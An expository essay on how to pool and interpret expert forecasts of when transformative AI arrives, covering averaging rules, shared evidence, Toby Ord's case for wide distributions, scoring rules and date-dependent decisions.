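For the invented forecasters Ada, Ben and Cleo, geometric odds give a 23% chance by 2030 and a 62% chance by 2040, which leaves 39% for the ten years in between. But the three gave those ten years chances of 30%, 32% and 23%, and pooling these directly by the same rule gives 28%. Averaging probabilities gives 28% either way. A commenter on the post suggested rescaling the pooled figures so that they add up. The post's author replied that the pooled chance of one outcome would then depend on which other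 outcomes the experts had been asked about.

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that forecasters who agree on the strength of new evidence get the same result whether they pool before or after updating on it. Suppose all three give a new result a likelihood ratio of 2. Each doubles their odds, so the geometric mean doubles too. Averaging probabilities gives different results depending on the order. If the forecasters update first, their probabilities for 2030 become 75%, 40% and 9.5%, which average 42%. If they pool first, their average of 30% becomes 46%.

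Both rules can fail badly when forecasters hold independent evidence. In an example from the post, two experts start at 50%, each finds separate evidence that counts 3 to 1 against an event, and each ends at 25%. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against the event, so the correct probability is 10%, lower than either expert's figure. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25% on separate evidence, the correct probability would be 50%. A pooling rule that uses only the two final figures gives the same result in both cases.

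A common remedy is extremising, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 and so pushes the probability away from 50%. For the experts who began at 50%, a power of 2 gives the correct 10%. This works because they started at 50% and shared no evidence. If they had both read the same report, 25% would have been right and extremising would have made the forecast worse.

Another commenter built a simulation in which all the experts watch one stream of evidence, but each stops watching at a random moment. Those who stop late know more and tend to hold more extreme views. Averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did better than averaging probabilities because it gives extreme views more influence. Something similar could be true of AI forecasting, since employees of leading companies see new models before anyone else. But a forecaster may also hold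 an extreme view because she is overconfident, and then giving her view more influence is a weakness.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), using answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. They measured each rule's Brier score, which is the squared gap between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat the averaged probabilities and the median, and extremising it by raising the odds to a power improved it further. The best power was somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9.

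Results from Metaculus are less favourable to extremising. On 847 yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the average of probabilities scored 0.122 (lower is better). Extremising the geometric mean with a power of 2.5 improved its score only to 0.115, and worsened it on another standard measure that punishes confident mistakes more severely. Giving recent predictions more weight mattered more than extremising or the choice of average, since the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130 without that weighting.

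For whole distributions, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, favour averaging percentiles. They prove that this gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, with less spread, and they found that it did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng also see a significant drawback in averaging probabilities, because it tends to widen the combined distribution. They describe trimming as an alternative, which controls the width by leaving out some of the forecasts. Trimming everyone but the middle forecaster leaves the median, which is Ben's 25% for 2030.

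Cooke reaches the opposite conclusion, using 49 studies in which 530 experts also answered 580 test questions from their own fields. The researchers knew the answers, so Cooke could check whether the truth fell inside the stated ranges about as often as it should. He rejected the averaged percentiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 of the 49 studies, severely so in 15 of them, but rejected the averaged probabilities in only two. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the same test individually, so averaging probabilities, which widens the combined range, corrected a real fault in their forecasts.

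The two findings are probably compatible. Professional economists forecasting next year's inflation use mostly the same data and seldom differ by much, so the extra width may be unnecessary. In the two studies that Cooke plots in detail, some experts gave ranges that did not overlap. Forecasts of transformative AI look more like the forecasts in those two studies.

Cooke also tested performance weights, which give more influence to experts who gave accurate and reasonably narrow answers to the test questions. These weights had the best combined score for accuracy and narrowness in 40 of the 49 studies, and he rejected them as inaccurate in three. The comparison somewhat favors these weights, because the same questions were used to set and score them.

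None of this evidence transfers easily to a singularity. A rule that does well on average over 847 questions can still be badly wrong on a few of them, but a singularity is a single event, and nobody will score the forecast for years. Extremising is especially doubtful. Applied to the invented pool with a power of 2.5, it would cut the 23% chance by 2030 to 5% and raise the 62% chance by 2040 to 78%, moving probability towards the middle of the distribution. That would be justified only if Ada, Ben and Cleo each had important evidence that the others lacked. There are also too few relevant test questions to set performance weights well, since a forecaster's record over 2025 and 2026 covers only the earliest part of her curve.

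Cooke's main result is the most relevant because it concerns experts who disagree about uncertain quantities, and overconfidence is probably at least as common among AI forecasters. The result supports averaging probabilities by default. Comparing that average with the geometric mean of odds shows how much the answer depends on the choice of method.

### Preparing the forecasts

Forecasts have to describe the same event before anyone can pool them. If one forecaster gives a date for an automated coder and another for transformative AI, someone has to estimate the delay between the two milestones and add it to the date of the earlier one. Adding the median delay to the median date is a mistake. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to come in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 3 or 15 years later. The medians add up to 2033, but the median of the nine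 equally likely combinations is 2041, because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the second milestone late. With realistic probability distributions, a computer can do the same calculation by drawing thousands of random dates and delays and adding each pair.

Forecasts may also rest on different conditions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already assumed this, but their supplementary materials had implied the opposite. A Metaculus forecast normally has no such condition. To compare the two, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

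The pooled forecast must also include the chance that the event never happens. If a forecaster's dates assume that it happens, each of her probabilities must be multiplied by her chance that it does, as was done for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If Cleo's dates made that assumption and she thinks the event only 80% likely, her chance by 2100 is 72% instead of 90%, and the averaged chance falls from 90% to 84%. She also no longer has a 90% date, because her probability never rises above 80%, so averaging dates cannot give a pooled 90% date.

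Old forecasts need updating for the years that have passed without the event. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2024 and 28% by 2030, which puts 18% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2030. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2024, the chance by 2030 would be that 18% divided by the remaining 90%, or 20%. This corrects only for the passing of time, and the team would also have to consider AI progress in those years.

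The hardest adjustment is for shared evidence. Forecasters read one another's work and the same charts, and several of them changing their dates because of one measurement is roughly as informative as one doing so. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had moved earlier by similar amounts. In November, everyone in Lifland and colleagues' group changed their dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

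A standard formula shows how quickly shared evidence reduces the value of extra opinions. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide about as much as two. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI dates, but it is clearly well above zero.

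A practical response is to group forecasts by their main source of evidence, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose three forecasters who rely on METR's time horizons each give 60% by 2030, and a fourth, who relies on the history of past technologies, gives 10%. A simple average is 47.5%, while treating the three as one group gives 35%. Grouping also takes judgement, because two people can interpret the same chart using quite different knowledge.

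### Weighting models against judgement

A trend model's assumptions are explicit, but it leaves out whatever its builders could not put into an equation, whereas a person can take everything into account but cannot fully explain how. Epoch AI weighted the two kinds of forecast separately in a 2023 review. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially right, and five sets of human judgements by how well calibrated they thought each source was.

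| Forecast | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Past shifts in economic growth | 16% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Emulation of a whole human brain | 3% | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Count of major AI insights | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| **Pool of the five models** | | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| **Pool of the five judgements** | | 25% | 57% | 88% |

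Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take, using comparisons such as a human lifetime of brain activity or the whole of evolution. It then projects when a developer could afford that much computation. Davidson's semi-informative priors are estimates of the chance of AGI by a given date, based on how many years researchers have tried to build it without success.

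Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities, reasoning that each model starts from different assumptions and that its weight represents the chance that those assumptions are right. For the human judgements, it used the geometric mean of odds, because those forecasters had already considered everything they knew. The median date was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The review does not merge the two results, but weighting them equally would have given a 42% probability by 2050.

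One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 83%, and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights, applied to the figures in the table, give a chance of about 41% by 2050, and the second's give about 16%. Epoch AI warned that the pooled dates were sensitive to these weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. The pooled figure for 2030 is 8%, which matches the highest figure from the five models, whereas a weighted average of their published figures is 6%. This difference probably arises because Epoch AI pooled fitted curves, which are inexact in the same way as those in AI Impacts' surveys.

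The rule mattered less where the forecasters agreed more closely. Atkinson, who updated the review to include Samotsvety's forecasts, fitted a curve to each team member's forecast and pooled the curves by geometric odds. The result was close to the team's own combined forecast.

Averaging dates would not have worked for the models, because the one based on a count of insights had a median beyond the year 3000. Even at a weight of 3%, it would have made the average median at least 28 years later than if that weight had gone to biological anchors.

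The review's method has two weaknesses. First, the models' weights add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that all five are wrong. A pool should reserve some weight for that possibility and give it to a deliberately broad distribution. Second, the judgements overlap with the models. One of the five judgements was Cotra's personal forecast, which she had derived from an updated version of her own biological anchors model. Samotsvety had also shifted towards models of a similar kind. A reader who pooled the judgements with the models would therefore have counted biological anchors at least twice. One comment on a forum copy of the review, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, asked for a clearer account of how independent the approaches were.

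The AI Futures Project combines models and judgement in sequence. In the August update, each author assigned weights to the model's three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder, which are based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The group combined the results into a weighted mixture, and each author then adjusted the output by hand.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment is the easiest to examine. With his settings, the model gave about a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This has the same effect as giving the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to an alternative forecast with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Even an alternative with no chance by 2030 would need about 14% of the weight to lower 70% to 60%. Writing the adjustment as weights lets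 others discuss whether a one-in-five chance that the model is badly wrong is too high or too low.

Eli Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had some evidence that such a correction helps. When the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He made a smaller correction this time because the new model is better tested.

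Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's, because the model's three methods had given him nearly the same answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute and he chose the parameters for all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views when choosing parameters, though it tried not to look at the results first.

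When forecasters have already studied a model, their forecasts are better treated as corrections to it than as independent forecasts. An analyst can start from the models and adjust them openly, as Halstead did, or pool only the forecasters' judgements. Giving both full weight counts the models twice and makes the combined distribution narrower than the evidence allows.

### A procedure, and the checks to publish with it

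1. Write down the event, the test for whether it has happened and any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. Convert forecasts of other events, or leave them out.
2. Turn each forecast into a full curve that includes "never", and remove the probability that fell in years already past.
3. Note the main evidence behind each forecast, and group those that rely on the same trend or model.
4. Choose the weights before calculating the pool, so that a welcome result cannot influence them. Reserve some weight for the possibility that every forecast is wrong.
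5. Average the probabilities for each year, first within the groups and then across them.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and publish all the results.

For the three invented forecasters, those repeated calculations would look like this:

| Choice | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities, equal weights | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% |
| Averaged dates | 15% |
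| Ada left out | 15% |
| Ben left out | 33% |
| Cleo left out | 43% |
| Ada and Ben grouped, because both rely on METR's trend | 24% |
| A fifth of the weight on a vague alternative with a 10% chance | 26% |

Leaving out Ada lowers the answer as much as averaging the dates does, leaving out Cleo raises it by nearly as much, and leaving out Ben hardly changes it. Such large effects are unsurprising with only three forecasters, but a larger panel can be just as sensitive if most of its members rely on the same chart. The check should therefore remove groups of forecasters who share a source, as well as individuals. Publishing the separate curves next to the pooled one lets a reader who distrusts METR's trend remove every forecast that depends on it and pool the rest.

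## What a wide spread of dates says and does not say

Any method of pooling the current forecasts gives a range of dates that spans decades. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a distribution this wide and stop trying to decide whether the early or the late forecasters are right.

### Ord's argument

Ord reasons from three premises:

- Informed people disagree about the date by decades.
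- Nobody is in a position to dismiss the other side. The forecasters come from different fields and use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. To hold a narrow range, someone would have to think it very unlikely that her equals see the matter more clearly than she does, although between equals that happens half the time.
- Many of the forecasters are very uncertain themselves. Every forecast that Ord reproduces from Epoch AI's 2023 review has an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

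He concludes that anyone who takes these people seriously should have a wide distribution too.

Forecasters still disagreed in November 2026. That month, Zvi reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, while Naam rejected the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But the gap has narrowed. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people who forecast late dates saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, while many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

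Part of the spread may come from vague definitions. Ord's examples of transformative AI include AI that causes mass permanent unemployment, doubles the rate of technological progress, or could take over the world. A commenter in a forum thread on the Forethought essay thought these could happen years apart and would have given each its own distribution. Another replied that in a world with such unemployment and progress, AI would be improving its own algorithms so fast that the ability to take over would soon follow. Ord answers such worries with an analogy. Hikers who climb into a cloud cannot name the minute they entered it, but they were still right to bring ropes. The analogy works if the possible gap between the events is small compared with the spread of dates, as a three-year gap is for a forecast that covers a century but not for one that covers five years.

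### Whether some forecasters deserve to be ignored

The sharpest objection is to the premise that nobody can dismiss the other side. One commenter in the thread thought Ord should at least have narrowed his range to something like the one given by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The commenter thought the sources for late dates were probably as unreliable as Ajeya Cotra's much-criticised biological-anchors model. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that forecasters' records do differ.

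Unequal reliability is a good reason for unequal weights, but it takes very unequal weights to make the distribution narrow. Suppose early forecasters give a 5% chance that a milestone comes after 2040, and late forecasters give 80%. If the late group has a weight of *w*, then

pooled chance of a date after 2040 = 5% × (1 − *w*) + 80% × *w*

This falls below 10% only if *w* is less than one-fifteenth. An 80% interval that ends by 2040 therefore requires trusting the early group more than 14 times as much as the late group. Eighteen months of results cannot support that, especially since many of the late group's wrong answers may come from one shared mistake. Ord's argument still holds despite the objection because it requires only that each group have a reasonable chance of being right, even if one is more reliable.

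The dispute is also smaller than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that Ord's median of 2038 is only two or three years later than Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top human experts. Ord and Lifland disagree more about how much probability to assign to distant dates.

A subtler problem is that forecasters defer to one another. Suppose Ann's evidence suggests a 60% chance of a singularity by 2030, and Bill's and Carol's each suggest 20%. The average is 33%. If Bill and Carol each move halfway towards Ann before they publish, they report 40%, and the average rises to 47%. Ann's evidence now has two-thirds of the weight in that average, although the published figures look like three separate opinions.

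Some well-known forecasters show signs of this. In August 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo discussed dates with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and then recommended an analysis by Greenblatt, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In a discussion of the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then withdrew the claim after looking more closely and admitted that the views behind it weren't very stable.

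In the thread on Ord's essay, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said he usually states figures close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's, so that deference doesn't cascade from one forecaster to the next. Adjusting for their views makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but also raises the probability he gives to a very early date.

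Double counting weakens Ord's argument less than one might expect. If two forecasters each move the same distance towards the other, their average doesn't change. If everyone moves towards one person, the average shifts towards that person's date, and the published forecasts agree more closely than the evidence behind them does. That usually makes a pooled distribution too narrow, which is a reason to widen it.

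The premise that forecasters are themselves uncertain was stronger in March than it is now. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat more confident in their August update, and by November their whole group thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. That milestone comes earlier than Ord's, and someone can be fairly sure of its date and still very unsure when the wider world will change. But anyone who adopted a wide distribution only because the best-known forecasters had one now has less reason to keep it.

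Nor does Ord's argument determine how wide a distribution should be. Kokotajlo's and his own both qualify as wide, though they differ considerably.

### Why no single year sums up either forecast

| | Kokotajlo, as Ord reported him in March 2026 | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
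| 10% chance by | 2027 | About 2029 |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | After 2050 | About 2126 |

Kokotajlo's curve peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by then. His median was four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the event would happen within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

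Ord's own curve is even more lopsided. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, about nine years after his 10% date and almost 90 years before his 90% date. If he gave only the median, listeners wouldn't learn that he sees a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI by 2029 and a one-in-ten chance that it still won't have arrived well into the next century.

Ord suspects that much of the public argument about dates comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are right on Ord's distribution. They could agree on every probability, with the first person stressing the possibility that matters most and the second the one that is most likely.

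In an interview recorded in July and published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord's median was still 2038, as it had been in March. He thought transformative AI within nine months was unlikely but could not rule it out. Kokotajlo's views have changed more. In October the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, that he gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. That milestone is harder than the one in the table, and his median for it is earlier, so the table's Kokotajlo column is best read as a record of his views in early 2026.

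### How people misread a wide forecast

Some people use uncertainty as an excuse to choose the date they like. Ord worries that a government minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible will plan for 2045 because it is more convenient. He compares this with a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor is right that the experts think a quiet year is likely, but he is ignoring the risk they reported.

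Other readers take a wide spread to mean that forecasters have no idea. Ord is partly responsible, since he told Wiblin that the best short summary of when AI will arrive is "We don't know", though he admits in his essay that a similar phrase understates how much information a distribution contains. Someone with no information might spread her probability evenly over the next hundred years, which would put less than 3% before the next US president takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo's figure for the same period was 28%, about ten times as much. "We don't know" is true in that nobody can name the year, but it would be equally true of the next large asteroid impact, and the two forecasts call for very different degrees of urgency.

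People also mistake the median for a deadline. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. One commenter had often heard even careful reasoners talk as though the median were the whole estimate, although half the probability lies after it. If 2027 passes uneventfully, Ord expects critics to dismiss the *AI 2027* scenario, and perhaps everyone who took it seriously, even though its authors' medians were later.

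A forecaster can prevent much of this by stating two probabilities instead of one year, such as "about one chance in four by the end of 2028, and about even by the end of 2030". This is still short, and readers are much less likely to mistake it for a deadline or an admission of ignorance.

### What a quiet year changes

Time passing without the event is itself evidence. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms. If the current term ends without the event, the forecaster has to remove its 28% and divide each of the other figures by the 72% that remains:

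| Presidential term | Chance in March 2026 | Chance after a quiet current term |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | – |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 49% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

If no singularity has occurred by the start of the 2029–2033 presidential term, the median forecast moves from 2030 to early 2033, but the chance of one during that term rises from 35% to 49%. A president who takes office in 2029 would therefore be wrong to treat the uneventful previous term as a reason to relax.

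How far a single quiet year moves the median depends on the shape of the curve. If the year had a probability *p*, then half of the remaining probability is (1 − *p*)/2, so the new median is where the original cumulative probability reaches *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or 50% + *p*/2. If *d* is the probability per year around the median,

delay in the median = *p* / (2*d*)

In the invented forecast from the first section, each of the next five years had a 3% chance, and the years around the median had 4% each. A quiet 2027 would therefore delay the median by 3/8 of a year, or four and a half months. For Kokotajlo's distribution, with about 10% in the first year and 9% a year around the median, the delay is a little over six months. Later quiet years would delay his median by more, because his distribution gives less probability to each year after 2030. The median moves back a full year only if the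 year that just passed was about twice as probable as the years around the median. This happens every year if the hazard rate is constant, as it is for the decay of a radioactive atom.

Many years without AGI can also change a forecaster's view of why it hasn't arrived. Ord told Wiblin that if scaling up AI has not produced extremely powerful systems by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two theories. If current methods are enough, she thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but if it needs a breakthrough, she thinks the chance is 10%. If 2035 ends without AGI, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the breakthrough theory, and her median forecast could move decades later. A single year without AGI is much weaker evidence. If the chances of AGI arriving that year are 10% and 1% under the two theories,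 her confidence in the breakthrough theory rises only from 50% to 52%.

So far the calculation uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. In practice, a year without AGI also produces many measurements of AI progress, which can easily outweigh that fact. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His date had moved at least a year earlier, even though ten months had passed without AGI. Stated dates are not pure forecasts, however. Hassabis acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

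Evidence can also delay a forecast date in a year of rapid progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but the large jump he had considered possible did not come. Anyone who had given that jump a substantial probability had to move that probability to later years or give it up.

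Forecasts have moved both later and earlier within months. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025, but by August it was the end of 2029, and by January 2026 it was December 2030, though the milestones differ slightly. By April 2026 his median for an automated coder had moved more than a year closer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why experts' dates had become later. By the time he published it, another large shift in opinion was well under way.

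Such swings are evidence for wide distributions. A forecaster's present uncertainty has to cover every revision she thinks she might make. If she expects new evidence to move her average date by about two years in either direction, the standard deviation of her distribution must be at least two years, and more if that evidence won't settle the question. A three-year range is too narrow for someone whose date moves by two years in nine months. Conversely, a finding that a forecaster fully expected should not move her date. Zvi makes this point about METR's report on Anthropic, asking what people had expected it to find, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their accelerating research.

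### Whether a wide forecast can fail

Even a forecast that covers a century can lose credibility year by year. The oldest useful example is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

No singularity came before 2005, as Vinge expected, and the late end of his window will be tested at the end of 2030. He did not say how surprised he would be by a date outside the window, so scoring his forecast requires an assumption. Suppose he meant a 5% chance before 2005, a 5% chance after 2030 or never, and 90% spread evenly over the years between. By the end of 2026, the years without a singularity have ruled out 81 of the 100 percentage points. Of the remaining 19, about 14 fall in 2027–2030. Because he never revised it,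 a forecast that sounded modest now implies a 73% chance of a singularity in the next four years.

Vinge's forecast has also become less credible relative to its rivals. On these assumptions, he gave a 19% chance that 2026 would end without a singularity having occurred. A sceptic who gave that outcome 90% would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 in her favour. The ratio would be smaller if Vinge had expected the event towards the end of his window, but his forecast would still have lost some credibility, even though no single day would have plainly proved it wrong.

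Scoring rules make such comparisons systematic. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and correct, and becomes more negative the less likely they considered the outcome. Suppose a forecaster divides the future into six five-year periods and "later or never". She has a favourite period and spreads the rest of her probability evenly over the other six options. The table shows how her average score over many such forecasts depends on how often her favourite is correct.

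| Probability on her favourite | Favourite correct 70% of the time | Favourite correct 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1.15 | −2.47 |
| 20% | −1.73 | −1.93 |
| 14%, the same as the others | −1.95 | −1.95 |

In each column, the best score goes to the forecaster whose stated probability matches how often she is right. A forecaster who can pick the right period 70% of the time loses a lot if she spreads her probability widely, and one who can pick it only 20% of the time loses a lot if she claims 70%. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and under them a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. A wide spread helps her score only when she lacks the knowledge to be more precise.

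We can start scoring forecasts before the event happens, because a period without it is also an outcome. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions can be compared this way if we treat them as forecasts of the same event, which is only roughly true. Ord gives about a 90% chance that it will not have happened by early 2029, and Kokotajlo gives 72%. If it has not happened by then, the likelihood ratio will be 1.25 in Ord's favour, and a reader who had trusted them equally would move to 56% for Ord. If it has happened, the ratio will be 2.8 in Kokotajlo's favour, and the same reader would move to 74% for Kokotajlo. One such period will not settle which of them was the better forecaster, but the evidence from several would add up.

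If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the date will fall outside Ord's 80% interval. That alone would not show that he had reasoned badly, since he expects one in five such intervals to miss. But if forecasters' 80% intervals missed half the time across many questions, those intervals would be too narrow.

### One distribution or a set of them

Some philosophers and statisticians think that evidence this thin doesn't justify any single probability distribution. They would represent ignorance with a set of distributions, each compatible with what is known. Averaging the probabilities of Ada, Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters of the previous section, gives the milestone a 58% chance by 2040. Someone who prefers sets would instead report a range from Cleo's 28% to Ada's 90%, without picking a number inside it.

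The case for using a set of probabilities instead of a single one starts from a difference between kinds of uncertainty. Most people would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know to be fair and to a bent coin they have never seen tossed, yet they know far more about the fair one. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that a single precise probability can express more information than the evidence contains.

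Supporters of a single distribution can reply that the difference appears once evidence comes in. After three heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but it rises to 80% for the bent coin if all degrees of bias seemed equally likely at first. That starting assumption is a choice, though, and such choices greatly affect forecasts of AI dates. Someone who is sure that AGI will come between 1 and 100 years from now, and who tries to assume nothing else, might give every year the same chance, which puts about 9% on the first ten years. She might instead consider 1 to 10 years as likely as 10 to 100, which puts 50% there.

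Using a set of distributions has its own difficulties. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets, offered one right after the other. Suppose they are bets on the milestone. The first loses $10 if it arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But for someone whose probabilities range from 28% to 90%, each bet is unfavourable under some distribution in her set, so she may refuse both and miss the certain $5. Defenders of sets answer that she should consider the bets together, since the pair is profitable under every distribution in the set. That works here, but it means they need a further rule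 for how to act on a set, and they disagree about which one.

Evidence can also make a set look less informative. If a new result has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of arrival by 2030, Cleo's 5% becomes 9.5% and Ada's 60% becomes 75%, which widens the range. Very strong evidence would eventually bring them together, unless someone in the set gives a probability of 0% or 100%, which no evidence can change. Sets are also harder to score. Ordinary scoring rules need one number, so they can't grade "between 5% and 60%" the way they grade Ada's 60%. A forecaster who reports only a set is therefore tested much less than one who reports a single wide distribution.

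Ord calls the uncertainty about AI "deep", a word policy analysts often reserve for cases where nobody can agree on the probabilities, yet he publishes a single curve. This is a sensible compromise if the separate forecasts appear beside it. The single curve can be scored and updated, while the separate forecasts show which conclusions depend on how they were combined. The dispute between Ada's 90% and Cleo's 28% matters in practice only if the two forecasts would lead to different choices. In that case, a planner who sees only the average of 58% won't know that her decision depends on whom she trusts.

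## Which decisions depend on the date

A decision depends on the date of an event if some credible date would change the best choice. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord describes a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. With ten years, it should build the earthworks as well. The date therefore affects whether the town should start digging, but it hardly affects whether to write an evacuation plan, which is cheap and useful whenever the volcano erupts.

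To apply the test to AI, a planner can take an early, a middle and a late date that informed forecasters find credible, such as 2028, 2038 and 2060, and ask what she would do if she knew each one was correct. If she would do the same thing in all three cases, she can make the decision without an opinion about the date.

A choice is likely to depend on the date if it takes a long time to produce results. Ord thinks a European project to build advanced AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten.

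A decision may also depend on the date if the chance to act will disappear. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that people who work on AI safety currently have close links with the leading AI companies. They would probably lose much of the influence these links give them if governments took over AI development or China took the lead.

The date also matters when a wrong forecast would cause losses that can't be recovered. A researcher who wrongly prepares for 2028 can usually use her skills on later problems, but lost credibility is harder to regain. In his Forethought essay, Ord worries that people who warn about AI will have lost much of their influence by 2035 if the changes they described still haven't come.

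### Projects that may finish too late

For a project that is useful only before the event, the basic calculation is

expected value = value if it finishes in time × (1 − chance that the event comes first)

Ord gives the example of writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give it a year or more to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book has about 80% of the expected value it would have without that deadline. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it has half.

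The author also has to compare the book with whatever else she could do. If a quick project would certainly finish in time, the book has to be more valuable by a factor of 1 / (1 − chance that the event comes first):

| Chance that the event comes first | Value the slow project keeps | How much better it must be than a quick one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 25% | 4 times |
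| 90% | 10% | 10 times |

A quick project can also finish too late. If its chance of doing so is 10% and the book's is 50%, the book needs to be only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as valuable as the quick project to be an equally good choice.

These penalties are modest compared with the gaps between people's options, since the best is often several times better than the second best. Ord guesses that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to pay off, is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI. His median forecast puts transformative AI 12 years away, which means even a ten-year project keeps more than half its value.

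The calculation depends only on the chance that the event comes before the project brings its benefits. Two people who agree on a one-in-five chance within five years should make the same decision about the book, even if they disagree about whether the most likely date after that is 2035 or 2070.

The formula assumes that a late project is worthless. If a book would keep 30% of its value when late, someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of being late should value it at 65% of the full amount, not 50%.

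### Why work may be worth more now

The formula also leaves out how many other people will work on the same problem. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, and thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late.

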